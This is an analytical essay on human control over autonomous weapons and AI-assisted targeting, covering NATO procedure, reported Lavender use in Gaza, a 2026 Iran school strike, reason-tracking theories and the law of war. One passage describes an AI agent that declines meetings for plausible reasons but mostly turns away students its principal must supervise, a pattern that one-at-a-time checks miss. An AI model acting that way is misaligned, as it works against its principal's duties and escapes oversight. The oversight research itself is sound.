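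### Planned targets and targets that appear during an operation

NATO calls targeting deliberate when staff have time to put a target through the whole targeting cycle, and dynamic when they do not. A dynamic target, such as a mobile missile launcher, is one that staff either did not expect or knew was in the area but had not found in time.

Dynamic targeting follows largely the same steps in less time. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a blog post that does not represent the organisation's position, Ekelhof explains that a pilot on such a mission may take off knowing only which area to patrol and when. Once a target appears, the pilot receives only the information needed for an effective attack, and may never learn what kind of target it is or why it is to be destroyed. The campaign's objectives and rules of engagement still apply.

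Using an autonomous weapon that searches an area, such as the Harpy, is more like dynamic targeting, because the weapon finds the individual target only after launch. The purpose may be clear enough in advance if the commander wants to destroy every launcher of a certain type. But no analyst has vetted the particular object, so the weapon relies on a match with the target profile instead.

Even a well-planned campaign can come to depend on dynamic targeting. According to Ekelhof, NATO members overestimated how many targets they could prepare in the Balkans, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State, and ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks. Forces then mostly react to events, which she compares to a game of Whac-A-Mole.

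### A pilot who never sees the target

In Ekelhof's main example, an F-16 pilot attacks a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact aim point, the recommended bombs, the weather forecast and an estimate of civilian harm. The risk to civilians is low as long as the pilot follows the planned precautions. The bombs steer themselves by satellite navigation.

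The pilot loads the coordinates and flies to where the bombs can reach the compound. Nobody expects the pilot to see the compound through the clouds. The computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses a switch, often without needing permission from headquarters at that moment. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law, but trusts superiors to have done that and trusts the aircraft and the bombs to work.

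The pilot of a crewed aircraft does roughly what Roff and Moyes's button-presser does, though most people would say that humans control the aircraft. One possible answer Ekelhof mentions is that the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target and so makes an informed decision. But she thinks it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot has meaningful control, and would instead ask how the military organisation ensures control over its critical decisions. Many people make these decisions at different stages, often before anyone has chosen a weapon, and she calls this distributed control. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, she concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

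Her argument explains why the pilot's case seems better than that of the woman at the console, who confirmed strikes from a list her superiors had accepted unchanged. Both act on a computer's suggestion, but only the pilot's superiors chose the target for a reason, checked the intelligence and estimated the harm. An inspector who watched only the pilot and the woman could not tell the cases apart.

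The example suits Ekelhof's argument, though, because the compound cannot move and few civilians are at risk. She acknowledges that a pilot on a dynamic mission may have a very different role in keeping an attack lawful. If the night were clear and a bus pulled up at the gate, the pilot might be the only person who could prevent a disaster.

Other research supports Ekelhof's view that weapon release gets too much attention. CNA (2018), an American organisation that analyses military operations, examined recent battlefield experience and concluded that a narrow focus on the trigger pull would not protect civilians adequately. It recommended a safety net of good practice in targeting, policy and testing. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argued that armed forces could lawfully use weapons without direct human input in many situations, provided they followed steps like NATO's and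 humans still decided when and how to use each weapon. Ekelhof's description does not support that claim by itself, because making important decisions before launch does not necessarily remove the need for a human decision afterwards.

### When many people share control

If a hundred people each control a small part of an attack, there may be nobody who controls the whole. Philosophers call the resulting difficulty of assigning responsibility the problem of many hands. Suppose the compound turns out to be a hospital. The analyst worked from an old photograph and expected a colleague to check it. The officer who vetted the target relied on the analyst. The lawyer gave a sound opinion about the building described in the file, the commander relied on the lawyer, and the pilot relied on all of them. Each may have acted reasonably, but none knew they were attacking a hospital.

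Ekelhof accepts that many people share responsibility for critical decisions, but argues that this gives them several opportunities to exercise control and correct one another. She admits that this complex process is prone to human error. She writes that new technology could shift responsibility towards commanders or developers, or create a lack of accountability if armed forces introduce it without considering these effects.

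Her reply is much stronger if the checks are independent. Suppose five people each have an even chance of noticing an error. If they look at separate evidence, all five will miss it only one time in 32. But if they all consult the same out-of-date file, they will probably all miss it, so requiring five signatures instead of one adds little protection.

NATO's process at least puts one person in a position to answer for the whole attack. The joint force commander approves the target list after hearing from advisers, and should know each attack's purpose, expected harm and proposed weapon. This would satisfy Moyes's condition that an understanding of the attack must come together at some point. But a commander can give this much attention to only a limited number of targets, and software can now propose targets much faster than staff used to.

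### Software that proposes targets

Ekelhof warned in 2018 that decision-support systems could be at least as influential as autonomous weapons, even though people make the final decision to strike. If a program selects the data that analysts see, or labels a person in a video as hostile, it affects which targets reach the approved list.

Armed forces turned to such software because they had more data than people could examine. The video from a single drone kept at least three technicians busy, and analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of what they received. The Pentagon set up Project Maven to automate some of this work, starting with software that labels activity in drone footage. Palantir's Maven Smart System now covers much more of the targeting process. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military staff can now use it to plan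 a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Israel "banks" targets before a conflict, using AI-enabled databases to track thousands of them.

Ekelhof thinks such technology could even increase human control by giving people a better understanding of the battlefield. If analysts no longer had to count vehicles in hours of video, they could spend more time judging whether a target matters. That benefit depends on commanders using the saved time for better checks rather than more strikes.

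### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. The article, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), was based on accounts from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, which Fortune (2024) could not verify.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant they had. The data behind it included some civil defence workers. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. Israeli intelligence knew that the system identified militants correctly only about 90 per cent of the time.

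A person still authorised each bombing. But according to Longreads's (2024) summary of the article, early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why the system had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One officer described the people approving targets as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

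Abraham also reported that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender marked. On several occasions, it permitted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. Citing *+972*'s reporting, The Conversation describes two related systems, Habsora, which proposed buildings to bomb, and "Where's Daddy?", which alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to a family.

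The Israeli military replied that the data is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2024). Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* points out that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. In a statement that the *Guardian* published, the military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. This supports Abraham's account of the permitted deaths but does not confirm how officers used Lavender.

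The two sides disagree about how carefully officers checked the targets, but both say that humans approved them. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the error rate of 10 per cent held across the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants, and checking that a target was male would have ruled out only the women among them.

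One officer told Abraham that the number of targets kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software lists 500 people at a cut-off score of 90, 5 per cent of them civilians, and 3,000 people at a cut-off of 70, 30 per cent of them civilians. Lowering the cut-off raises the number of civilians on the list from 25 to 900. If a fifth of those civilians are women and the officers remove every woman, 20 civilians remain on the shorter list and 720 on the longer one. The officers do the same check and approve every strike in both cases, but whoever chose the cut-off has far more influence than they do over who dies.

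A fixed allowance for civilian deaths also settles much of the decision about an attack in advance. An officer who knows only that 20 deaths are permitted can approve a strike without asking what killing this junior militant would achieve, though proportionality depends on the answer. The army could have treated the number as a maximum and required officers to judge the proportionality of each attack below it, but 20 seconds would leave little time for that. Even with more time, officers might have deferred to the list, as people in experiments on automation bias often deferred to automated recommendations.

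### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that his forces were using a variety of advanced AI tools to make decisions faster. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, by the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of Maven. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to review each one, since many people work at once and planners can prepare targets before a war.

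The software's contribution is less clear. According to the Arms Control Association, officials say that Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons. Accounts conflict about the role of Claude, an Anthropic AI model that works with Maven. The Decoder relays a claim that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* cites a source close to the company who said that the military used Claude extensively in Iran, but that Claude did not draw up target lists.

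The dispute matters most for the bombing of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a *New York Times* report in the Oman Observer, describes satellite images that show a fence between the school and the base by 2016. Later changes included public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The school also had a website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

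The explanation for the strike comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously. By late November the Pentagon had not released its inquiry, though one official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. People briefed on the preliminary findings told the *New York Times* that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. An Associated Press video on Dailymotion cites an official as saying that an analyst had identified the school years earlier, but that this information did not spread widely among US agencies.

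In September, independent experts working for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US government rejected their report.

If planners had aimed at the school, someone tracking the missile would have seen nothing wrong with its course. A supervisor with a recent image of the building might have noticed the sports field and stopped the attack, which counts in favour of supervision. But staff should have caught the error earlier, during target development, when they are supposed to vet a building's function before anyone approves it as a target.

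Whether AI contributed is disputed. Futurism reports that the inquiry examined that possibility, but officials called the strike human error. Semafor's sources also blame people. Semafor reports that reviewers had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared recent satellite photographs with older ones. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but carried it into decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it. This is plausible, but confirming it would require knowing how long reviewers spent on the school and whether they would have spent longer without the software. The United States chose when to start the war, so its planners were probably not reacting to a sudden threat when they put the building on the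 list.

An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved multiple layers, which fits the problem of many hands. If each reviewer relied on the same label, more reviewers would have added little protection. As with the cut-off score in Gaza, a classification someone made earlier could determine who died, even though people approved the strike.

The wider evidence on accuracy is also limited. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. This weakens its advocates' claims but does not show that Maven caused the rise in deaths, because a military that carries out more strikes may kill more civilians with or without AI.

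Better software might have helped in Minab. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to review. This would bring in separate evidence, which another signature would not. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, a job that belongs to the assessment phase.

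Even if a program could perfectly distinguish schools from bases, commanders would still have to decide which bases were worth bombing. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that these systems serve mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. According to *Axios*, Cooper told Washington in July that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November.

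## Must a weapon respond to human reasons to be under human control?

If the officials' account of Minab is right, the missile went exactly where its planners aimed it. They controlled its path, but their reason for the strike, which was to hit a military base, did not keep it from destroying a school. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a theory of control that accounts for this difference. They hold that a weapon is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour depends in the right way on human reasons and some person understands it well enough to answer for what it does.

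### Guidance control

Their theory starts from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, from whom Schwarz also takes her standard of moral agency, argue that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires two things of the process that leads to the action:

- *The process responds to reasons.* When there is a strong reason to act differently, the person can recognise it and act on it in a fairly wide range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble on the street may accept that she ought to help, but her phobia keeps her indoors.
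- *The process is the person's own.* She has taken responsibility for it, knowing that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for them. Brainwashing rules this out. Tossing a coin to settle an important matter does not, because she chose to rely on the coin and cannot blame it for the result.

Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning they think people can be responsible even if ordinary causes explain everything they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find this useful because it does not tie responsibility to a power that only humans have. If responsibility requires only the right kind of process, that process can include machines. They therefore apply the test to the whole arrangement of commanders, operators, displays, software and rules, and ask whether the people and the weapon together respond to the right things.

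### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn responsiveness to reasons into a condition they call tracking. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which they illustrate with a tennis match. Someone watching a Wimbledon final leaves to make coffee, returns to see Federer serving for the match against Nadal, and switches off, sure that Federer has won. In fact, rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. Federer does go on to win, so the belief is true, but it is not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

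A weapon can likewise hit the right target by luck. Under the tracking condition, its behaviour must vary with two things:

- *The relevant facts.* If children were at the target, the system would register them, and if there were none, it would not.
- *The relevant human reasons.* If the people behind the attack had different moral reasons for acting, the system would behave differently.

The weapon does not have to understand the reasons, just as the mercury in a thermometer does not have to understand the temperature.

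The second condition, tracing, develops the idea that the process must be one's own. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. With a weapon, many people may make the earlier decisions. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon understands, or is in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. It is not enough for one person to understand the weapon and another to accept responsibility.

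### Near and distant reasons

Tracking leaves open which reasons matter. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, point out that one action can have many reasons. A driver steers right because she intends to leave the motorway, because she plans to go home, and because she wants to sleep well and do her job properly the next day. They arrange reasons on a scale from near ("proximal") to distant ("distal"). Near reasons are simple and close in time to the action, while distant reasons are broader and may belong to other people, as when a government expresses its reasons through traffic laws. Only the order of reasons on the scale matters, so the intention of someone on Earth to avoid a crater is still a near reason even though a vehicle on Mars may take 14 minutes to respond.

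Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and the Tesla's driver died. The car responded to near reasons, since it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But he also planned to arrive safely, and once he stopped paying attention, the car could not carry out that plan for him. Its designers could have made it slow down and pull over when he ignored its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control if it makes the vehicle respond better to the relevant reasons.

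With a weapon, the operator's intention to strike a particular object is a near reason. The commander's plan is more distant, and the law of war and society's norms are more distant still. A button for approving or stopping a strike connects the weapon to the operator's intention. But the purpose of the attack is a distant reason, so a weapon can respond to every press of the button without serving that purpose.

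In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. They imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students, whom she has a duty to supervise. Someone who checked the refusals one at a time might never notice the pattern. A weapon could similarly destroy one lawful target after another without attacking the radars that threaten the commander's aircraft.

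### A radar beside a hospital

Suppose a commander wants to fly transport aircraft past an enemy town. She launches a loitering munition that detects radar emissions to destroy a mobile air-defence radar in the nearby fields. After launch, the enemy tows the radar into a hospital car park. The radar is still a military target, and some purposes might be important enough to justify attacking it there. But her purpose is not, because the aircraft could take a longer route, and she would call off the attack if she knew where the radar was.

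In one version, a rested operator with plenty of time supervises the munition and must approve the strike. Her screen shows the radar's type and signal strength, but not what is around it. She carefully confirms that the signal matches and approves the strike. The munition has tracked her near reason, since it would have stopped if she had told it to. But she would have approved the same signal from an empty field, so neither she nor the munition responded to the hospital, and tracking fails even though she did her job well.

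In another version, nobody watches the munition. Before launch, the commander's staff load a map of hospitals and forbid strikes within 500 metres of any of them. The munition calculates that the radar is inside one of these zones, does not attack, and eventually ditches in a lake. It would have attacked if the radar had stayed in the fields, and the staff would have set a smaller zone if the commander had thought the radar worth a greater risk. The munition's behaviour therefore depends on both the hospital and the commander's reasons, with no operator involved.

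However, the munition responds to the hospital only because the hospital is on the map. If the enemy's medics had put up a field hospital that afternoon, the munition would still have attacked. It would also attack a radar in the fields after the flight was cancelled. An operator with a camera, a working radio link and knowledge of the commander's plan could respond to more of these changes.

| Arrangement | Radar beside a mapped hospital | Radar beside a new field hospital | Flight cancelled, radar in the fields |
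|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who sees only the signal | Strikes | Strikes | Stops if headquarters tells her |
| No operator, forbidden zones on a map | Holds fire | Strikes | Strikes |
| Operator with a camera who knows the plan | Stops if she sees the hospital | Stops if she recognises it | Stops if headquarters tells her |

So tracking does not make supervision pointless, provided that the supervisor has the right information and knows what the attack is for. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini 2020) discusses the Harpy NG, a version of the Harpy that can patrol for several hours. It argues that human control is still needed as a "fail-safe" during the mission, because the conditions that justified the launch may no longer hold if civilians enter the area.

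Tracing can fail in this example as well. Suppose the engineers know that the munition cannot detect an unmapped hospital, but don't feel responsible for its use because they assume that commanders will keep the map up to date. The commander accepts responsibility for the attack, but believes that the munition recognises hospitals by itself. No one in this case both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call a responsibility gap. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, warns that without clearly assigned roles the blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. Here that operator could be someone who knew less than either the engineers or the commander.

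This is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven only partly agree with Roorda, who thinks that procedures like NATO's can keep autonomous weapons under control. They accept that a person can control an attack from far away and long beforehand, but they doubt that commanders can do everything the procedures would require. Citing Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, they list what a general would have to assess before launch, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off immediately. A general given this duty may not have the training to carry it out.

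### When reasons conflict

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the weapon to respond to *human* reasons but do not specify whose. They regard that as a moral choice that depends on the setting. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest two rules that a designer might use:

1. Respond to a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Of the reasons that remain, respond to the nearest.

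They imagine a driver called John who wants to hurry past the scene of an accident. His car takes over the steering, pulls in and tells him to help, as the law requires. If the operator of the munition wanted to strike the radar beside the hospital out of anger, the commander's plan or the law of war could take precedence over her wishes under the same rules.

But a more distant reason is not always a better one. Suppose a general plans to destroy every radar in the province by morning, but the operator sees patients in the car park and presses stop. The munition would ignore her unless its designers had also included a still more distant norm against the attack. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that other rules could implement other policies. One alternative would be to let any authorised person stop a strike, whatever the plan. That seems much safer for an attack on a radar, but it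 could endanger people when the weapon is defending them from incoming missiles.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) raises a further problem. The fact that an attack would kill patients may be a reason for anyone to prevent it, including the operator, the commander and the engineers. If so, a weapon's response to this fact does not show who controls it. Baum and colleagues reply that people have reasons because of their roles. A commander has duties to the patients because she ordered the attack, so a system that tracks those duties is tracking her reasons in particular. This reply suits armed forces well, since they define roles unusually clearly. It helps to establish who is responsible, but not what the weapon should do when two people's roles give them conflicting reasons. Veluwenkamp prefers a simpler solution, in which tracing alone determines who is responsible.

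Sometimes even one person's reasons do not settle what to do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that such cases are a problem for both tracking and tracing. Suppose the munition finds two radars, and attacking one would endanger a few farm workers while attacking the other would endanger a medieval church. If the commander has no view on which is worse, attacking either radar is compatible with her reasons, but her reasons do not determine which one the munition attacks. Baum and colleagues want people to specify beforehand when a system must refer a decision back to a human, for instance when it is too uncertain. That would help here if the munition could detect such a case and still had a radio link. Without a link, it could at least hold its fire.

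### How to measure tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system's responsiveness to human reasons to be demonstrable and verifiable. An obvious test is to change one reason at a time and see whether the system's behaviour changes. *CARE-Drive* (2026) presents a method of this kind for self-driving cars, which assesses whether an AI model's driving decisions respond systematically to reasons people have stated explicitly. The method compares only inputs and outputs, so testers do not need to see inside the model.

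For the munition, engineers could simulate many attacks with and without a hospital next to the radar and calculate:

responsiveness = P(strike | no hospital) − P(strike | hospital)

Here P is the proportion of simulated attacks that end in a strike. In an invented example, a munition that detects only emissions strikes 95 per cent of the time whether or not a hospital is present, so it scores zero. One with a good map strikes 95 per cent of the time without a hospital and 2 per cent with one, so it scores 0.93. A munition that never fires also scores zero, because it spares the hospital but would not have fired without one either.

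Such tests cannot rule out rare failures. Even if the munition spared the hospital in all 300 simulated attacks, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent. Engineers can also vary only the circumstances they have thought of, while an enemy will look for others. And someone still has to decide how reliable the system must be, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say depends on what it is for.

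A test of the weapon alone also leaves out the people who use it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of drivers' behaviour with the drivers' questionnaire answers and comments. It compares cars in which the driver and the automation share the steering with cars in which they hand control back and forth. Researchers need both kinds of evidence because people can feel in control when they are not. The approach could be useful for weapons, but results from cars may not carry over to a battlefield where the enemy tries to deceive the sensors.

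### A weapon that tracks bad reasons

Now suppose the commander knows that the munition cannot detect hospitals and does not care. The munition makes the same strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar commander, who carries out an unlawful attack by deliberately using a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. In their view, the weapon satisfies both conditions, because it responds to what she wants it to respond to and she understands the weapon and her responsibility.

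It seems odd that this ruthless commander has meaningful human control when a careful commander, misled about the munition, does not, but they accept this result. They treat meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a weapon to be morally acceptable, and the ruthless commander is guilty because she is in control.

Veluwenkamp thinks this account tracks the wrong kind of reason. He distinguishes motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of acting. Someone who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. He argues that Fischer and Ravizza must mean normative reasons, since a drug addict responds to her own cravings but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. On this reading, the ruthless commander's munition fails the tracking condition, because the hospital is a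 reason not to attack whether or not she cares about it. Veluwenkamp could still hold the commander responsible through tracing.

Veluwenkamp is probably right about Fischer and Ravizza, but their theory does not excuse the commander either. Guidance control requires the ability to respond to good reasons, and a wrongdoer may have that ability and not use it. The commander could have taken the hospital into account when she decided to launch, so her decision was under her control even though the munition could not respond to the hospital after launch. A rule that required weapons only to track their users' own reasons would permit her attack, so it would also have to require that those reasons be lawful.

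### The view that autonomous control is human control

A 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, which does not represent the organisation's position, argues that "autonomous control is human control". People write the software that determines how an autonomous weapon behaves, including the process by which it learns, if it does. On this view, choosing such a weapon replaces a decision that someone makes during the attack with a procedure that people defined earlier, rather than with a machine's decision.

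This does not make every programmed weapon acceptable. According to the post, *meaningful* control requires whatever human or technical measures will ensure that the operation follows the commander's intent, the law and other constraints. Only sometimes will that take a person in or on the loop. Other arguments for human involvement, such as the dignity of the victims or the fear that robots will make wars easier to start, are not really about control. The post suggests that if these arguments are persuasive, states should make human involvement a separate requirement. Wood also thinks that people can keep control of an unsupervised weapon by limiting its operation and specifying its targets beforehand.

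Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would agree that control does not require someone to be present during the attack. But they distinguish causal control from the rational control that makes people responsible. The programmers' code causes the munition to strike the radar beside the field hospital, much as a phobia causes someone to stay indoors. Humans wrote the code, but that does not make the strike responsive to any human's reasons. The claim that autonomous control is human control is therefore true in a weak sense, but it leaves open whether that control is meaningful.

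The claim is harder to defend for weapons that learn. Roff rejected such weapons because commanders would struggle to know their likely effects. When a reader of the post brought them up, the reply was that developers would have to keep anything a machine learned within legal and ethical limits, and test that they had done so. The reply did not settle whether developers would have to anticipate every possible change in behaviour.

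The law may also require verification after launch. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) argues that attackers have to verify the actual object they are going to strike. If the weapon has yet to find that object at launch, earlier decisions about a class of targets cannot complete the verification. This does not establish that a human must do the rest, since Sari divides verification between operator and machine.

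What the weapon can do therefore determines whether human involvement at the time of attack needs a separate justification. If only a person would recognise the field hospital, having that person there is part of controlling the attack. If the munition could recognise it just as reliably and not strike it, the case for a supervisor would need another basis, such as human dignity.

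## What do the law of war and the 2026 Geneva text require?

Under the law of war and the text that government experts adopted in Geneva in September 2026, most duties fall on the people who decide beforehand what an attack is for and what it may hit. Neither requires an operator to watch or approve every strike. But attackers must also call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and they can hardly do so if nobody is monitoring it.

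### Duties before an attack

The most detailed rules are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States and Turkey have not joined it, but customary law binds every state to many of the same rules.

Article 52 of the Protocol sets two tests for a military objective, and an object has to pass both. It must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object can contribute to military action in four ways:

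- *By nature*, like a tank, a warship or a military radar.
- *By location*, like a mountain pass that troops have to cross.
- *By purpose*, meaning its intended future use, like the ferry that an army plans to requisition.
- *By use*, like a school where soldiers are sleeping.

A sensor can often recognise objects that are military objectives by nature, because a tank has a distinctive shape and a military radar has distinctive emissions. Objects that qualify by location, purpose or use are much harder to recognise. A school looks the same from above whether pupils or soldiers are inside, and no sensor can detect a plan to requisition a ferry.

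The test of military advantage concerns the purpose of the attack. Destroying a bridge may cut off the enemy's supplies this week and achieve nothing next week, after the front has moved. Someone who doesn't know what the attack is meant to achieve cannot apply this test. An officer who bombs a bridge only because it is on a list therefore has to trust that someone else applied it.

Article 57 places the main precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They can complete most of them before launch, but not all:

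| Duty | What it concerns | Can people complete it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only what offers a definite military advantage (Article 52) | Purpose | Yes, unless circumstances change |
| Verify that the target is a military objective (Article 57) | Scope | Yes for a known object, disputed for a class of objects |
| Choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm (Article 57) | Scope | Yes |
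| Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive (Articles 51 and 57) | Purpose and scope | Yes, because it concerns what attackers expect |
| Of several targets that offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least (Article 57) | Purpose and scope | Only if planners know the possible targets |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that has become unlawful (Article 57) | Watching | No |

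The duty to choose the target that endangers civilians least is hard to meet with a weapon that finds its own targets. Suppose the enemy has three radars of the same type, one of them beside a clinic, and destroying any one would open the same gap in the air defences. Planners who know where the radars are must spare the one beside the clinic. If they send a Harpy to attack any radar of that type, it may dive on the one beside the clinic because it detected that radar's signal first. The planners could reply that the duty applies only when a choice is possible, and that they had no choice because they did not know where the radars were. But then they also could not have estimated the harm from hitting each one. If they knew about the clinic, they could solve both problems by excluding it from the search area.

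Verification raises a similar difficulty if, as Sari argues, planners cannot complete it for an object that the weapon has yet to find.

Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective, attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one, and attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A weapon that patrols perpetually would be very hard to launch without breaking this rule, because the people who launch it set no time limit on its effects.

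The article also forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. This is one of the few places where the law limits how broadly a commander may define an attack. It is unclear how the rule applies to autonomous weapons. Its drafters were concerned with area bombing, which also destroys whatever lies between the objectives. Twenty small munitions that each hit one vehicle may leave the houses between them standing. But a commander who approves an attack on "all military vehicles in the town", with a single estimate of civilian harm, may overlook a vehicle parked outside a clinic. That mistake is closer to the one Article 36 warned about, in which armed forces approve a large operation based on its total expected outcome.

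### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The article does not specify to whom this must become apparent. It also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which could mean that attackers must keep checking for these conditions. On a narrower reading, they must act on such information if they receive it but need not keep looking for it.

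Ordinary weapons support the narrower reading. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and few lawyers would conclude that all artillery is unlawful. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a munition that circles for six hours gives almost everything below it time to change. The comparison with artillery therefore becomes less useful as the search gets longer.

The law can also require supervision in a particular attack, without requiring it in all attacks, because planners must take all feasible precautions when they choose a weapon. Protocol III to the CCW, on incendiary weapons, defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances. Suppose the commander on the hillside had a second munition, with a camera and a link that the enemy could not jam. If it would have destroyed the radar just as well, he should probably have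 used it. If he had only the first munition and a helicopter crew to rescue, the law may well have allowed him to launch it.

A machine could carry out part of the duty, such as by not firing when it identifies a hospital. The commander would still be answerable for relying on it, because the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed in December 2025 that the law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines.

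Even strong supporters of a treaty do not argue that the law always requires live control. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of a debate in the group's final week, includes a statement by the ICRC that humans must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but do not necessarily have to control the weapon directly. The ICRC said that Switzerland, Ireland and France had made the same point that morning. Britain stressed that Article 57 requires judgements about *expected* harm and *anticipated* advantage, and Singapore added that the law does not require perfect prediction.

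Control over effects is still a demanding standard. To control the effects of the munition over the hillside, the commander needs to know who might be near the radar. If he cannot find out beforehand, he needs a way to find out later.

### The draft of December 2025

The experts' working draft of 18 December 2025 converted these general duties into measures for autonomous weapons. It would have prohibited using such a weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, GGE on LAWS wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed, and that states should ensure it by steps such as these:

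- *Chain of command.* A responsible chain of command operates the weapon. A human assesses the legal obligations, particularly as regards the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, with due regard for ethics.
- *Scale.* The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly because they limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
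- *Mission parameters.* The system cannot significantly change these without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
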